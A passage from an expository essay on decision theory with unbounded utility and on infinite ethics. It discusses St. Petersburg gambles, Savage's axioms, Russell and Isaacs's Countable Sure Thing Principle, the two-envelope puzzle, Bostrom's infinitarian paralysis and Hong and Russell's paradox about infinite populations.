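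An improved version of the St. Petersburg game pays 3 instead of 2 if heads comes on the first toss and is otherwise the same. Each game is better than any finite amount, so each is better than every possible outcome of the other. By P7, each is at least as good as the other, so they are equally good. But the improved game sometimes pays more and never pays less, so it is better by Savage's other axioms. An agent that satisfies all of the axioms must therefore have an upper limit on its utility. The same argument with doubling losses gives a lower limit.

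Wakker reports that people have mostly blamed P6 and P7 for this result, but he blames *completeness*, the requirement that the agent can compare any two acts. He proves a version of Savage's theorem in which the agent satisfies the other axioms but need not compare every pair of acts, and its utility can then be unbounded. The theorem covers acts with finitely many outcomes, and acts with infinitely many outcomes but finite expected utility. If one cuts off the best outcomes of such an act at a high enough level, the loss of expected utility is as small as one likes. The theorem therefore covers a normally distributed payoff but not the St. Petersburg game, where the part above any cut-off has infinite expected utility.

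*Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the fault lies in Savage's axioms. It weakens them so that some agents with unbounded utility satisfy them, along with everyone who satisfies Savage's version. The new theory gives the St. Petersburg game an infinite value and leaves out games like Baker's alternating one. The post compares this to measuring the area under a curve. Some curves have no well-defined area, but that doesn't mean there must be a largest real number.

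One reader objected that this was like claiming to have avoided Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting by leaving out the elections that cause trouble. People who think they might face one of the awkward games do have preferences about it, and the new theory leaves those preferences out. The author replied that Savage's axioms exclude even more, since nobody with such preferences can satisfy the axioms.

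The author seems to be right about the theorem. Wakker calls completeness the most questionable condition in decision theory, and it is hard to see why an agent would be irrational just for having no view on how two bizarre games compare. Savage's theorem is therefore weak evidence that rational agents have bounded utility. The reader's complaint is still reasonable, because an agent offered one of the excluded games gets no advice.

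The theorem also depends on how many acts there are. According to the post, Jeffrey's theory allows unbounded utility because it doesn't let one construct gambles at will, and the agent faces only the gambles that its world contains.

### Tickets with the same chances

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009), in *Preference for equivalent random variables*, derive a conflict from different principles. One, which we can call the equal-chances rule, is that two gambles are equally good if they give the same probability to every payoff. Another, the swap rule, is that if two gambles are equally good, then gaining one and giving up the other is exactly as good as no change. A third is that a sure gain is better than nothing.

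*Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) presents the proof with two coins. Let W be the payoff of a St. Petersburg game played with the first coin. The second coin is tossed once. Ticket A pays 2 if the second coin lands heads and 2W if it lands tails. Ticket B pays 2W on heads and 2 on tails.

| W | A and B on heads | A and B on tails | A + B | A + B − 2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 | 6 | 2 |
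| 4 | 2 and 8 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 and 16 | 16 and 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 and 32 | 32 and 2 | 34 | 2 |

Ticket A pays 2 with probability 1/2. It pays 4 if the separate coin lands tails and W is 2, which has probability 1/4. It pays 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. W and B have the same chances of each payoff, so by the equal-chances rule A, B and W are equally good. By the swap rule, A − W and W − B are then each as good as getting nothing, and so as good as each other. By the swap rule again, their difference, A + B − 2W, is as good as getting nothing, even though it always pays 2.

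This cannot happen if the game has a last toss. Suppose it ends after N tosses and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then. W is now worth N, while A and B are worth N + 1 each, because each can pay 2^(N+1) and W cannot. The extra 2 in A + B comes from these larger top prizes. The endless game has no top prize, so A, B and W have the same chance of paying each prize, but A + B still pays 2 more than 2W.

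The example can also produce a sure loss in only two trades, whereas McGee's Dutch book needs infinitely many bets. Suppose someone owns A and B and will swap each of them for W plus half a unit, since either swap looks like a small improvement. The two new tickets together pay 2W + 1, but A and B would have paid 2W + 2, so the owner is certain to lose one unit.

The owner can avoid the loss by comparing total holdings rather than single tickets. A + B is always 2W + 2, while W + B is either 3W or W + 2, depending on the separate coin. These totals have different probability distributions, so the equal-chances rule does not imply that someone who owns B should be indifferent between A and W. This is a reason to give up the swap rule, under which the value of a trade does not depend on what else the agent owns.

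Seidenfeld and colleagues give up the equal-chances rule instead. Meacham keeps it and, as Goodsell reports, calls it a "Moorean fact", meaning roughly that we are more certain of it than of any argument against it. Goodsell also keeps it, partly because the swap rule requires information that agents rarely have. If you can play a St. Petersburg game with the usual coin or use a spare coin for the first toss, the equal-chances rule makes the two options equally good. To apply the swap rule, you would have to know how the spare coin would have landed if you had used it. The difference between the options is always zero if the spare coin would have landed the same way as the usual coin, but it has no expected utility if the spare coin might have landed differently.

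One reason to keep the swap rule is Goodsell's result that a slightly stronger version of it implies several principles that decision theorists otherwise have to assume separately, including Savage's sure-thing principle and part of Colyvan's relative expectation theory. The equal-chances rule is also less useful than it looks, because it applies only when the chances are exactly equal. If one of two coins is very slightly biased towards a longer game, its expected advantage over the other is infinite. Even so, the swap rule looks easier to give up. It is plausible in ordinary cases because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, but that reason doesn't apply here because both expected values are infinite.

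### Lin's wasted journey

A theorem of Russell and Isaacs is a bigger threat to unbounded utility because it relies on a principle that is much harder to give up. They introduce the theorem with the trip on which Lin wastes her fare. A seller in another town offers her $100 and a ticket for a separate St. Petersburg game in exchange for her own ticket. The return fare is $50, so Lin expects to come out $50 ahead.

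She reads on the seller's doorstep that his ticket has won $16. He is now offering her $116 for a ticket she values above any finite sum, so she refuses and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever his ticket had won, so going and then refusing the swap was certain to turn out worse than staying at home.

Lin could try to avoid this by predicting her own choices. She would then stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs give another case for such an agent. The seller is on his way to her. If she lets him in, he will tell her what her ticket has won, then offer to swap it for his unplayed ticket if she adds $100. She knows she will accept, because an unplayed ticket minus $100 is worth more to her than any prize. But until she learns what her ticket has won, the two tickets seem equally good, so she thinks the swap would cost her $100. She therefore pays $50 to keep him away,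 although she could have let him in, refused the swap and saved the money.

She could also make a plan and stick to it even when it no longer looks best. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up on decision theory as a guide for every decision except the choice of plan.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Savage's sure-thing principle is a rule for reasoning by cases. If you would prefer the cinema to the beach if it rains, and also if it does not, you should prefer the cinema even when you don't know the weather. The *Countable Sure Thing Principle* extends this to infinitely many cases. Suppose exactly one of a list of cases must be true, and each has a positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each case, B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better than A given at least one case, B is better overall.

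Lin violates the principle. She prefers her own ticket given any particular result for the seller's, and she prefers the seller's given any particular result for her own, so the principle implies that each ticket is better than the other. This argument requires only a ticket that is worth more than each of its prizes, which an agent with unbounded utility can always construct from finite gambles and dominance. It does not use the equal-chances rule or require Lin to be able to compare every pair of gambles.

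Russell and Isaacs also give a short proof that no gamble can be better than all of its possible outcomes. Suppose that X is such a gamble, with outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …. A lottery with the same probabilities, in which every prize is a ticket for X, gives the same chance of each outcome as X, so it is just as good. But each of its prizes is better than the corresponding outcome of X, so by the principle the lottery is better than X. X is then better than itself, which is impossible.

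The same reasoning supports Savage's P7. Suppose X is at least as good as every outcome of Y. Then a lottery whose prizes are all tickets for X is at least as good as Y, outcome by outcome, so X is at least as good as Y. There are therefore reasons to accept P7 beyond technical convenience, and someone who keeps unbounded utility by dropping completeness still has to address them.

### Limitedness

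Russell and Isaacs derive a condition weaker than bounded utility, which they call *Limitedness*. It rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. Suppose the baseline is staying at home. The aquarium is at least twice as good as the park if an even chance of the aquarium or staying at home is at least as good as a sure trip to the park. If such a sequence never ended, one could use it to build a game, like the St. Petersburg game, that would be better than all of its outcomes.

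Maggie, who finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park, satisfies Limitedness. Nothing is better for her than certainly going to the aquarium, so the doubling soon stops. But she violates the *Archimedean axiom*, which says that no option is infinitely better than another, relative to a baseline. Limitedness thus allows a heaven of infinite utility but rules out an endless sequence of finite lifespans, each twice as good as the last.

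The distinction matters because the philosopher James Joyce defended bounded utility by arguing that infinite utility leads to violations of dominance. Russell and Isaacs reply that it does so only if one represents infinite utility by the single symbol ∞, which makes a chance of heaven as good as a certainty of it. They regard the Archimedean axiom as a way to make the mathematics easier, and the Countable Sure Thing Principle does not require it.

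Given the usual axioms for finite gambles, Limitedness is equivalent to an infinite version of the independence axiom, which is the form the principle takes when only probabilities and outcomes matter. Preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when one can represent the utility of each outcome by a possibly infinite list of numbers between −1 and 1. To rank two gambles, one compares their expected values for the first number on the list, and moves on to the next number only if there is a tie.

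Under the principle, a person may care infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the next day's, but not infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the previous day's, because there would then be an endless sequence of ever greater goods. Russell and Isaacs admit that no intuition supports this difference, and they accept it only because it follows from the principle.

### The two envelopes

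The two-envelope puzzle has the same structure as Lin's case. One of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one, and someone offers to let you switch. If yours contains x, the other contains either 2x or x/2. If these are equally likely, the other envelope is worth 1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × x/2, or 1.25x, so you should switch. But the same reasoning would apply if you had picked the other envelope.

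The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* explains that this version starts from a mistaken assumption, because nobody should think that double and half are equally likely for every possible x. With real money, for example, someone who finds more than half of all the world's money knows that the other envelope cannot contain twice as much.

John Broome pointed out in 1995 that for some ways of filling the envelopes, switching has a higher expected value than keeping your envelope, whatever you find in it. Suppose the smaller amount is 2^n dollars with probability 1/3 × (2/3)^n, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If you find $1, the other envelope contains $2. If you find any larger amount x, the other envelope contains half as much with probability 3/5 and twice as much with probability 2/5. Its expected value is 0.3x + 0.8x = 1.1x, so you should switch. Yet it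 would be absurd to prefer the other envelope before opening yours, since the situation is symmetrical.

If there is a largest possible amount, such as $1,024, anyone who finds it should keep it. The loss from switching in that one case exactly balances the gains from switching in all the others. Broome's envelopes have no largest amount, and the expected value of each is infinite.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the mistake is to infer that the other envelope has a higher expected utility overall because it has a higher one given each amount you might find. The inference fails because both expected utilities are infinite. But this leaves open whether a rational agent can prefer to switch after finding any amount, yet be indifferent before looking. These preferences violate the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Some philosophers treat the envelopes and the St. Petersburg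 game as counterexamples to closely related principles about expected value, and one could say that the Countable Sure Thing Principle has counterexamples too. Russell and Isaacs suspect that the principle is instead a reason to reject the preferences.

Goodsell's version of the puzzle uses the tickets A and W. If you learn that W is 8, A becomes an even chance of 2 or 16, which is worth 9. Whatever W turns out to be, A is worth one more, so the Countable Sure Thing Principle makes A better than W. But A and W give the same chance of each outcome, so the equal-chances rule makes them equally good. Goodsell shows that a similar contradiction remains if one assumes completeness and the equal-chances rule only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. This makes it hard for a believer in unbounded utility to avoid the contradiction without rejecting the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

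### Do the finite and infinite principles have the same justification?

Russell and Isaacs's central claim is that the best reasons for the finite sure-thing principle support the infinite one just as well. A lottery with 100 tickets, like those the economist Maurice Allais used against expected utility theory, helps show what these reasons are. You can choose to receive either $5 million if the winning number is between 1 and 10, or $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. Many people would choose the $5 million option. But if they first learned that the number was between 1 and 11, many would rather take a certain $1 million than risk getting nothing. If they learned that it was above 11, they would be indifferent, since both options would pay nothing. These people therefore prefer the $5 million option overall, even though they would not prefer it in either case.

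Someone with these preferences may pay not to hear whether the number is between 1 and 11. This seems irrational, because they are paying to avoid free information and could have had a better result for certain by listening and sticking to the $5 million. Arntzenius adds that if a friend who shares your beliefs and values learned more than you but could only advise you how to act, you should surely follow the advice. People who violate the sure-thing principle sometimes want to avoid such advice. None of these reasons depends on how many things one might learn, and all of them count against Lin. Russell and Isaacs also point out that questions with infinitely many possible answers are normal. For example, before you look out of the window, no finite list covers exactly how things might look.

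Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne might reply that in infinite cases rationality does not require agents to avoid every dominated option. Russell and Isaacs distinguish two arguments for this view, one of which is that there may be infinitely many plans, each worse than some other, as there are for Eve. But Lin has only three plans, and none is certain to be better than staying at home.

The other argument concerns choices made in stages. Arntzenius and colleagues say that an agent who cannot control its later choices may be unlucky rather than irrational, since neither choice is a mistake when the agent makes it. Russell and Isaacs answer that this defense does not depend on infinity. It would equally excuse the person who pays not to hear about the lottery number, so anyone who relies on it must also give up the argument from staged choices for the finite principle. This seems right, so a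 defender of Lin needs a different reason to treat the infinite case as special.

There may be such a reason in how Lin behaves when the games are finite. Suppose both games end after 1,000 tosses, so that each ticket is worth $1,000 to her. If she makes the trip, she will swap only if the seller's ticket has won at least $1,024, which has a probability of 1 in 512. This plan is worth about $1,939 to her after the fare, because the rare swaps bring in so much. She should therefore be glad to pay for the news about the seller's ticket. Longer games make the swap less likely but increase the value of the trip. She is certain to refuse the swap only if the games have no last toss.

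The person in Allais's lottery makes a mistake about a gamble with finitely many outcomes, while Lin's preferences among such gambles are faultless. This difference does not refute Russell and Isaacs, because Lin is still irrational if it is always irrational to respond to new information by choosing a dominated plan when an undominated one is available. But some people accept the finite principle because violating it leads to losses in gambles that anyone might face, and this reason does not extend so easily to infinitely many cases. Russell and Isaacs say that some other arguments for the finite principle, including those about long-run results and about sets of bets made at one time, may not extend either.

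### Keeping unbounded utility

Bounded utility also has implausible consequences, and these provide the main case against the Countable Sure Thing Principle. McGee observed that if the value of a person's future happiness has an upper limit, the person should give up a thousand years of utter happiness, starting at some future date, for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs note that his argument assumes the Snickers bar adds the same utility however the rest of the person's life goes.

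Goodsell gives a similar argument about saving lives. A fair coin toss will determine whether the world has one happy inhabitant or has 100n people born, all but n of whom die as babies. Before the toss, you can arrange for the inhabitant of the small world to get an extra chocolate bar, or for everyone in the large world to survive and live happily. If happy lives can add only a limited amount of utility, then for some large n the n survivors bring the total close to the limit. Saving the other 99n lives then adds less utility than the chocolate bar, and since both worlds are equally likely, you should choose the chocolate, which Goodsell finds ridiculous.

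Allowing infinite utilities, as Limitedness does, helps little here. Russell and Isaacs say they are especially moved by arguments about saving large numbers of people, and are not sure what to think. They would be suspicious of the Countable Sure Thing Principle, although they regard the arguments for it as very close variations on some of the strongest arguments for expected utility theory.

One could try to keep both unbounded utility and the principle by denying that anyone faces a St. Petersburg gamble. Frank Hong and Martin Smith each argue that whatever a person knows has probability 1, and that people know an upper limit on the utility any available gamble could yield. On this view, you might know before the first toss that a coin will not land heads 100 times in a row. Goodsell objects that you would still become more certain of this after seeing tails on the third toss, which would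 be impossible if its probability were already 1. He also imagines a dartboard divided into infinitely many regions, each with some positive chance of being hit. A gamble that yields 1/p units of utility if the dart hits a region with probability p has no finite expected utility, and it is unclear why knowledge about darts should rule it out.

Goodsell would rather give up the Countable Sure Thing Principle, at least if utility is unbounded. He proves that the other principles are consistent without it. His theory, DTU, includes unbounded utility, completeness, Savage's finite sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance. This answers Wakker, who knew of no "sensible" complete ordering of acts when some have infinite or undefined expected utilities. Giving up the countable principle also does limited damage, because an agent that follows DTU and makes only one choice never picks an option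 that is certain to turn out worse than another available one. This guarantee doesn't extend to a series of choices, so Lin can follow DTU and still waste her fare.

A consistency proof shows only that no contradiction follows from the axioms, and does not make Lin's behaviour any more sensible. The ordering in Goodsell's proof also relies on an ultrafilter, as Ord's hyperreal values do, so nobody could write it down in full and use it to make decisions.

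Another problem affects gambles that are not paradoxical. DTU implies that an agent should value gambles with finitely many outcomes at their expected utility, but it does not imply this for every gamble with finite expected utility. Martin's insurance policy, which pays $100 for every birthday without limit, is an example. A version that stops after some number of birthdays gives a lower bound on the policy's value, but no finite gamble gives an upper bound, because the full policy can pay more than any finite gamble. An agent could therefore satisfy every axiom of DTU and still value the policy above its expected payout.

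Goodsell points out that the most natural argument for using expected utility here uses the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Someone who rejects the principle can add the missing verdict as a separate axiom without contradiction, but then needs another reason to believe that axiom.

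## Infinite populations and the claim that every theory has the same problem

The gambles and bets so far have mostly concerned what is good for one agent, but moral theories also have to rank outcomes that affect many people. Infinite populations make this difficult even when nothing is uncertain. Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, ranks outcomes by total welfare, the sum of how well each person's life goes. If there are infinitely many people, that sum may be infinite or undefined no matter what anyone does. Critics have used this against utilitarianism, and some of its defenders reply that other moral theories have the same problem.

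### Infinite totals

Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1. The total is infinite, and it stays infinite if we raise ten of them to 2 or reduce a million to 0. If infinitely many people have a welfare of 1 and infinitely many have −1, there is no definite total, because the sum depends on the order in which we add them. It is infinite if we count two happy people for each unhappy one, since every group of three adds 1, and minus infinity if we count two unhappy people for each happy one. The expected value of the Pasadena game depends on order in the same way.

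In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) calls the result *infinitarian paralysis*: if no act can change the total, it is morally indifferent whether we cause a genocide or prevent one. He thinks current cosmology makes an infinite universe likely, but the argument needs only a nonzero probability that the universe is infinite, since every available act then has the same infinite or undefined expected value. Ranking outcomes by average welfare does not help, because nobody can change the average of an infinite population by helping ten people. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of the worst off, has the same problem.

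People can escape Pascal's wager by denying that they value heaven infinitely, but Bostrom points out that utilitarians can't avoid infinite values this way. Under utilitarianism, the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, so an infinite population of happy people is infinitely good.

A more promising reply is to add up differences, as Colyvan does for gambles. If ten people each gain 1 and nobody else is affected, the change is an improvement of 10. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a more general rule for worlds with the same people. One world is better than another if every finite group of people can be enlarged to a finite group for which the first world has the higher total, and still has it however many more people are added. For example, a world where everyone has 2 is better than one where a single person has 3 and everyone else has 1, because its total is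 higher for any group of three or more. But the rule gives no answer when each world is better for infinitely many people, and Bostrom counts this approach among the least promising.

Tarsney and Wilkinson are more hopeful in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. They argue that utilitarian views have reasonable prospects of being extended to infinite worlds, and that on many such extensions, an agent who can affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if nothing else existed. This seems right for ordinary acts. A utilitarian objects to genocide because of what it does to the victims, and we preserve that objection if we add up the differences between outcomes instead of comparing their totals. To this extent, paralysis is a modelling limitation. But Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that the problem remains unsolved for improbable but possible physical scenarios in which our acts have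 infinite predictable effects.

### Pareto and impartiality

When two outcomes differ for infinitely many people, even modest principles can conflict. Suppose the same people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, exist in two worlds. In world A, everyone with an even number has welfare 1, and everyone else has 0. In world B, only people whose number is a multiple of four have welfare 1, and everyone else has 0.

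| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ... |
| World B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ... |

A is better than B for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody. By the *Pareto principle*, an outcome that is better for some people and worse for none is better overall, so A is better overall than B.

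*Impartiality* requires that it make no difference who has which level of welfare. We can match each happy person in B with the person in A who has half their number, so that 4 goes with 2, 8 with 4 and 12 with 6. We can then match the unhappy people in B with those in A in order: 1 with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 5, 5 with 7, and so on. Everyone in each world has exactly one partner in the other, with the same welfare. B is therefore A with the welfare levels rearranged, and by impartiality the two are equally good.

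If there were only eight people, four would be happy in A and two in B, and no rearrangement could turn one into the other. One can also avoid the conflict by restricting impartiality to rearrangements of finitely many people, which *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* distinguishes from rearrangements of infinitely many. A and B differ for infinitely many people, so the restricted principle does not imply that they are equally good. But the usual reason for impartiality is that nobody matters more than anyone else, and it is hard to see why that reason would stop applying when infinitely many people change places.

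Pareto is just as hard to give up. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell 2024) discusses an example by Joel Hamkins and Barbara Montero in which there is one person at each integer level of welfare, and everyone then gains 1. Afterwards there is still one person at each level, so impartiality implies that the gain is worthless, even though everyone is better off.

One could try Jaynes's method of approaching the infinite case through finite ones. Among the first n people, about n/2 are happy in A and n/4 in B, so A seems better. This works for A and B, but in other cases the answer depends on how we number the people. Compare A with a world C, in which only persons 1, 5, 9 and so on are happy. In the original order, A has twice as many happy people as C. But if we list people in the order 1, 5, 2, 9, 13, 4, 17, 21, 6, ..., with two who are happy in C for each one who is happy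 in A, then C has twice as many, though nobody's welfare has changed. People who are unhappy in both worlds can go anywhere in the list. *Infinite utility* (2021) reports near consensus that people have no natural order, though points in time arguably do.

Using the order of time leads to another conflict. In a variant of a case by James Cain, infinitely many immortal people start out happy, and on day n, person n becomes miserable forever. On any given day, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are miserable, but every person is happy for a finite time and then miserable forever. It seems perverse to call this world good because each day looks good.

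Measuring welfare over space works no better. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On infinite ethics* (2022) that a theory that measures welfare by volume recommends pulling an infinite row of happy planets slightly closer together, even if that means creating an arbitrarily large finite number of hellish ones. Nobody on the happy planets would notice the difference. In a forum discussion of the essay, one reader asked whether a utilitarian who needs such a measure has given up impartiality and still cannot rank the sets that no measure covers. That seems a fair summary of the difficulty with taking limits here.

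### Hong and Russell's paradox

Hong and Russell show that even if we keep Pareto and accept only the restricted form of impartiality, another conflict appears when outcomes are uncertain.

Their simplest case is set in Hilbert's hotel, which has a room for every positive whole number and a guest in each. The manager can play a single St. Petersburg game for everyone, in which each guest gets 2^n units of happiness if heads first comes up on toss n. Or he can give the guest in room 1 a sure 2 units, the guest in room 2 a sure 4, the guest in room 3 a sure 8, and so on. The game has an infinite expected value for each guest and the alternative has a finite one, so the game seems better for everybody. But suppose heads first comes up on toss 3. The game gives everyone 8, while the alternative gives two guests less than that and infinitely many guests at least 16. The same thing happens whichever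 toss first comes up heads, so the alternative is certain to turn out better overall.

This case needs guests who can enjoy unlimited happiness, and anyone who thinks utility is bounded can dismiss it. The second case needs only cake. The guests form a red team and a blue team, and each team consists of cohorts, with 2^(n²) people in cohort n. That makes 2 people in the first cohort, 16 in the second, 512 in the third, and so on. The manager has two options:

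- *One Team Wins*: a coin toss picks a team. The manager then tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, everyone in cohort n of the chosen team gets a cake.
- *Both Teams Can Win*: the manager tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n + 1, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets a cake. If it happens on the first toss, nobody does.

A guest in cohort n has a 1/2^(n+1) chance of a cake under either option. The two options are therefore equally good for every guest, and by *ex ante Pareto* (a prospect that is at least as good for each person is at least as good overall) they are equally good overall. But judged by the number of cakes, they are not equally good.

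| First heads on toss | Cakes in One Team Wins | Cakes in Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

One Team Wins produces more cakes in every state, so it is better by *statewise dominance*, the principle that a prospect is better if it is certain to turn out better.

The conflict disappears if there is a last cohort. Suppose there are only three cohorts and heads first comes up on toss 4. Then Both Teams Can Win gives out 1,024 cakes and One Team Wins gives out none, so neither option is certain to do better. With infinitely many cohorts, there is always a larger one to win under One Team Wins.

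The expected number of cakes is also infinite under both options. In a finite hotel, a utilitarian could defend ex ante Pareto by saying that the expected total is the sum of each person's expected share. That defence fails here, much as the defence of the swap rule fails for St. Petersburg tickets. Ex ante Pareto still has a more direct appeal, because no guest has any reason to prefer one option to the other.

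Hong and Russell's theorem replaces counting cakes with two weaker assumptions. *Interpersonal Compensation* requires that whatever finitely many people give up, some benefits to finitely many others would more than make up for it. *Stochastic Compensation* requires that for any chance of a prize, an equal or greater chance of some prize would be at least as good for the same person. These two assumptions contradict the combination of ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance.

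Many views besides utilitarianism satisfy both assumptions. Prioritarianism does, and so do natural versions of sufficientarianism, on which it is good to benefit people who already have enough only if everyone else has enough too. A view on which equality matters in itself can too. The assumptions are also compatible with Buchak's theory of risk and with many theories that ignore small probabilities.

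Interpersonal Compensation is weaker than it may sound. Thomas Scanlon imagined an electrician suffering terrible shocks so that a vast audience can keep watching a broadcast. Someone who thinks no audience is large enough to justify the shocks can still accept the principle. It implies only that if the electrician gave up some great benefit, such as a hike he had dreamed of all his life, large enough benefits to enough other people could make up for it.

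### Four ways out

Some theories, including one that Bostrom discusses, give up statewise dominance. Hong and Russell hardly consider this an option. We evaluate uncertain prospects because we want good outcomes, and they think a theory that ranks the prospect that is certain to turn out worse higher no longer serves that purpose.

Giving up Stochastic Compensation means ignoring some possibilities for reasons other than their low probability. One could, for example, ignore any run of tails longer than some limit as too far-fetched to consider. One Team Wins is then better for guests in the cohort right at the limit, because their chance under the other option depends on one more toss. But if Both Teams Can Win also gave everyone a hundred cakes whenever the run of tails went past the limit, those guests would have twice the chance of winning a hundred times as much. Views that ignore such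 runs would still count One Team Wins as better for those guests, which is hard to believe.

A third response is to deny that gains to some people can always make up for losses to others. One could multiply each person's welfare by a weight and choose weights that add up to a finite number. If there are fixed limits on how good or bad a life can be, all the totals are then finite. Without such limits, a total can still be infinite, for example if welfare doubles from each person to the next while the weights halve. But the weights can't be equal, so some people matter more than others. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* concludes by another route that a rational agent who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. The alternative is that one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for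 every person. Muddying one's shoes to save a drowning child would then not make the world better, because it is slightly worse for the rescuer.

Finally, one could reject ex ante Pareto. Some philosophers already think that what matters is the overall pattern of good and bad experiences, not who has them. Others could say that how things turn out for each person matters, but the risks each person faces do not matter in themselves. On either view, a prospect that reduces everyone's risk of some harm can be worse overall, by reasoning like that of the two teams. This may be the least bad of the four options, since the verdict we would be rejecting depends on adding up infinitely many people's chances. But it leaves us unsure when reducing a risk to everyone is an improvement.

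### Does a shared problem count against anyone?

Carlsmith concludes in his essay that infinite ethics undermines the hope for a simple utilitarianism that accepts whatever it implies, but also that it is "everyone's problem". In one online exchange, a critic cited the essay as a reason to doubt utilitarianism, and a defender answered that infinite ethics is a problem for everyone. This defence assumes that almost any moral theory gives some weight to consequences. Someone who believes in rights and special duties to family usually also thinks that, other things being equal, it is better to save more lives, so they too need a way to compare infinite worlds. If no theory has one, the lack of one can't be a reason to prefer a rival to utilitarianism.

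Bostrom agrees that the problem extends well beyond utilitarianism, but he doesn't treat this as an excuse. He says paralysis should count as "a reductio by everyone's standards", and that if it refutes theories that add up value, it will also refute many others that include an adding-up component.

Bostrom seems to be right about this. Theories may share a problem because they share a false premise, and a premise can be false however many theories accept it. Paralysis follows from ranking worlds by totals in ordinary infinite arithmetic, so every theory that does this needs to change. Likewise, Hong and Russell's theorem refutes every theory that accepts all four of its principles. The shared-problem defence works only against someone who uses the problem to favour one of these theories over another. For instance, it works against a prioritarian who cites the theorem against utilitarianism,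 because the theorem does not depend on anything the two theories disagree about.

Some theories may also lose less guidance than others. Suppose a theory forbids killing, lying and stealing, and tells people to choose the permitted act with the best consequences. If consequences no longer distinguish between acts, this theory still forbids killing, while a purely utilitarian theory gives no guidance. Bostrom considers the outlook for mixed theories like the first "slightly more hopeful". They would still need a way of comparing consequences to explain why one should rescue two strangers rather than one, but losing some guidance is better than losing all of it.

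But it matters how a theory avoids the loss. The view that refuses to trade off one person's gains against another's satisfies all the other principles in Hong and Russell's theorem, but it does so by giving almost no guidance, even in finite cases. It can't recommend pulling a child out of a pond, so avoiding the loss in the infinite case is poor evidence for it.

### An objection aimed at utilitarianism

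In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the version of utilitarianism that maximises expected total welfare is either irrational or undermines its own support. The argument assumed only that nobody can be certain of any upper limit on how much welfare their actions might affect, so it did not need an infinite population. If that assumption is right, total welfare is unbounded and there can be St. Petersburg gambles over it.

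The charge of irrationality was based on a case like Lin's, in which a utilitarian pays a genie $50 not to reveal how such a gamble will turn out.

The charge of self-undermining concerned the arguments that support utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person's good and the overall good both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the overall good respects ex ante Pareto, then the overall good is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Another argument for utilitarianism relies on *separability*, the principle that which option is better doesn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Derek Parfit used an example of this principle against average utilitarianism, arguing that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians can't be relevant to whether someone should have children today.

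The forum post cited two theorems about such principles. One by Goodsell shows that stochastic dominance and impartiality conflict with a relative of ex ante Pareto, given the weak assumption that adding two more people to some population makes things better or worse. One by Jeffrey Russell shows that they also conflict with separability. Both theorems use populations that are finite in every outcome but have no upper limit in size. The writer concluded that the principles that seemed to support utilitarianism undermine it when extended to such populations.

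Readers objected to several steps. One pointed out, as a defender of Jeffrey might, that nobody needs to be certain of a limit if the probabilities fall fast enough as the stakes grow. The writer replied, much as Hájek did, that a small credence in an infinite expectation is enough to cause the problem. This reply seems stronger than the objection unless there is a reason to rule out such distributions completely.

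Another reader, a utilitarian, argued that beyond some enormous level of welfare we have no evidence favouring one act over another, so the very large outcomes cancel out. The writer answered that preventing human extinction might have effects with no certain limit, and that these would depend on what we did. A third reader thought the genie impossible, because a finite brain could not take in an arbitrarily large answer. That objection to the genie is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the two theorems, which don't require anyone to learn anything.

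The most general objection was that infinities produce paradoxes everywhere, so it is tidier to blame infinity than to give up a different principle each time. The writer replied that some infinities are harmless. An agent with bounded utility can handle gambles with infinitely many outcomes, so infinitely many outcomes can't be the whole explanation of the paradoxes. But Satan's apple troubles almost every theory, and the writer agreed that such cases are easier to set aside.

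Some readers objected to the original title, which described utilitarianism as irrational or self-undermining. The writer replaced it with a milder one about the arguments for utilitarianism, and added a section acknowledging that the results also count against many other views. But the writer still thought the results weakened the case for utilitarianism more, because it had relied most on arguments like Harsanyi's. Some prioritarians already reject ex ante Pareto because they give extra weight to people who end up badly off, so they lose less if that principle fails.

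This is a good answer to the shared-problem defence, but it supports a more modest conclusion than the one in the original title. Losing an argument for a theory does not show that the theory is false. Utilitarianism also keeps some of its support, since the writer acknowledged that the principles are consistent for finite populations without risk and still favour adding up welfare there. How much support it loses depends on whether the reasons for ex ante Pareto and separability apply equally to gambles with no largest possible outcome. The Egyptians seem just as irrelevant to someone facing such a gamble, so separability, at least, is hard to restrict to finite cases.

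## Finite versions of the infinite cases, in calculation and experiment

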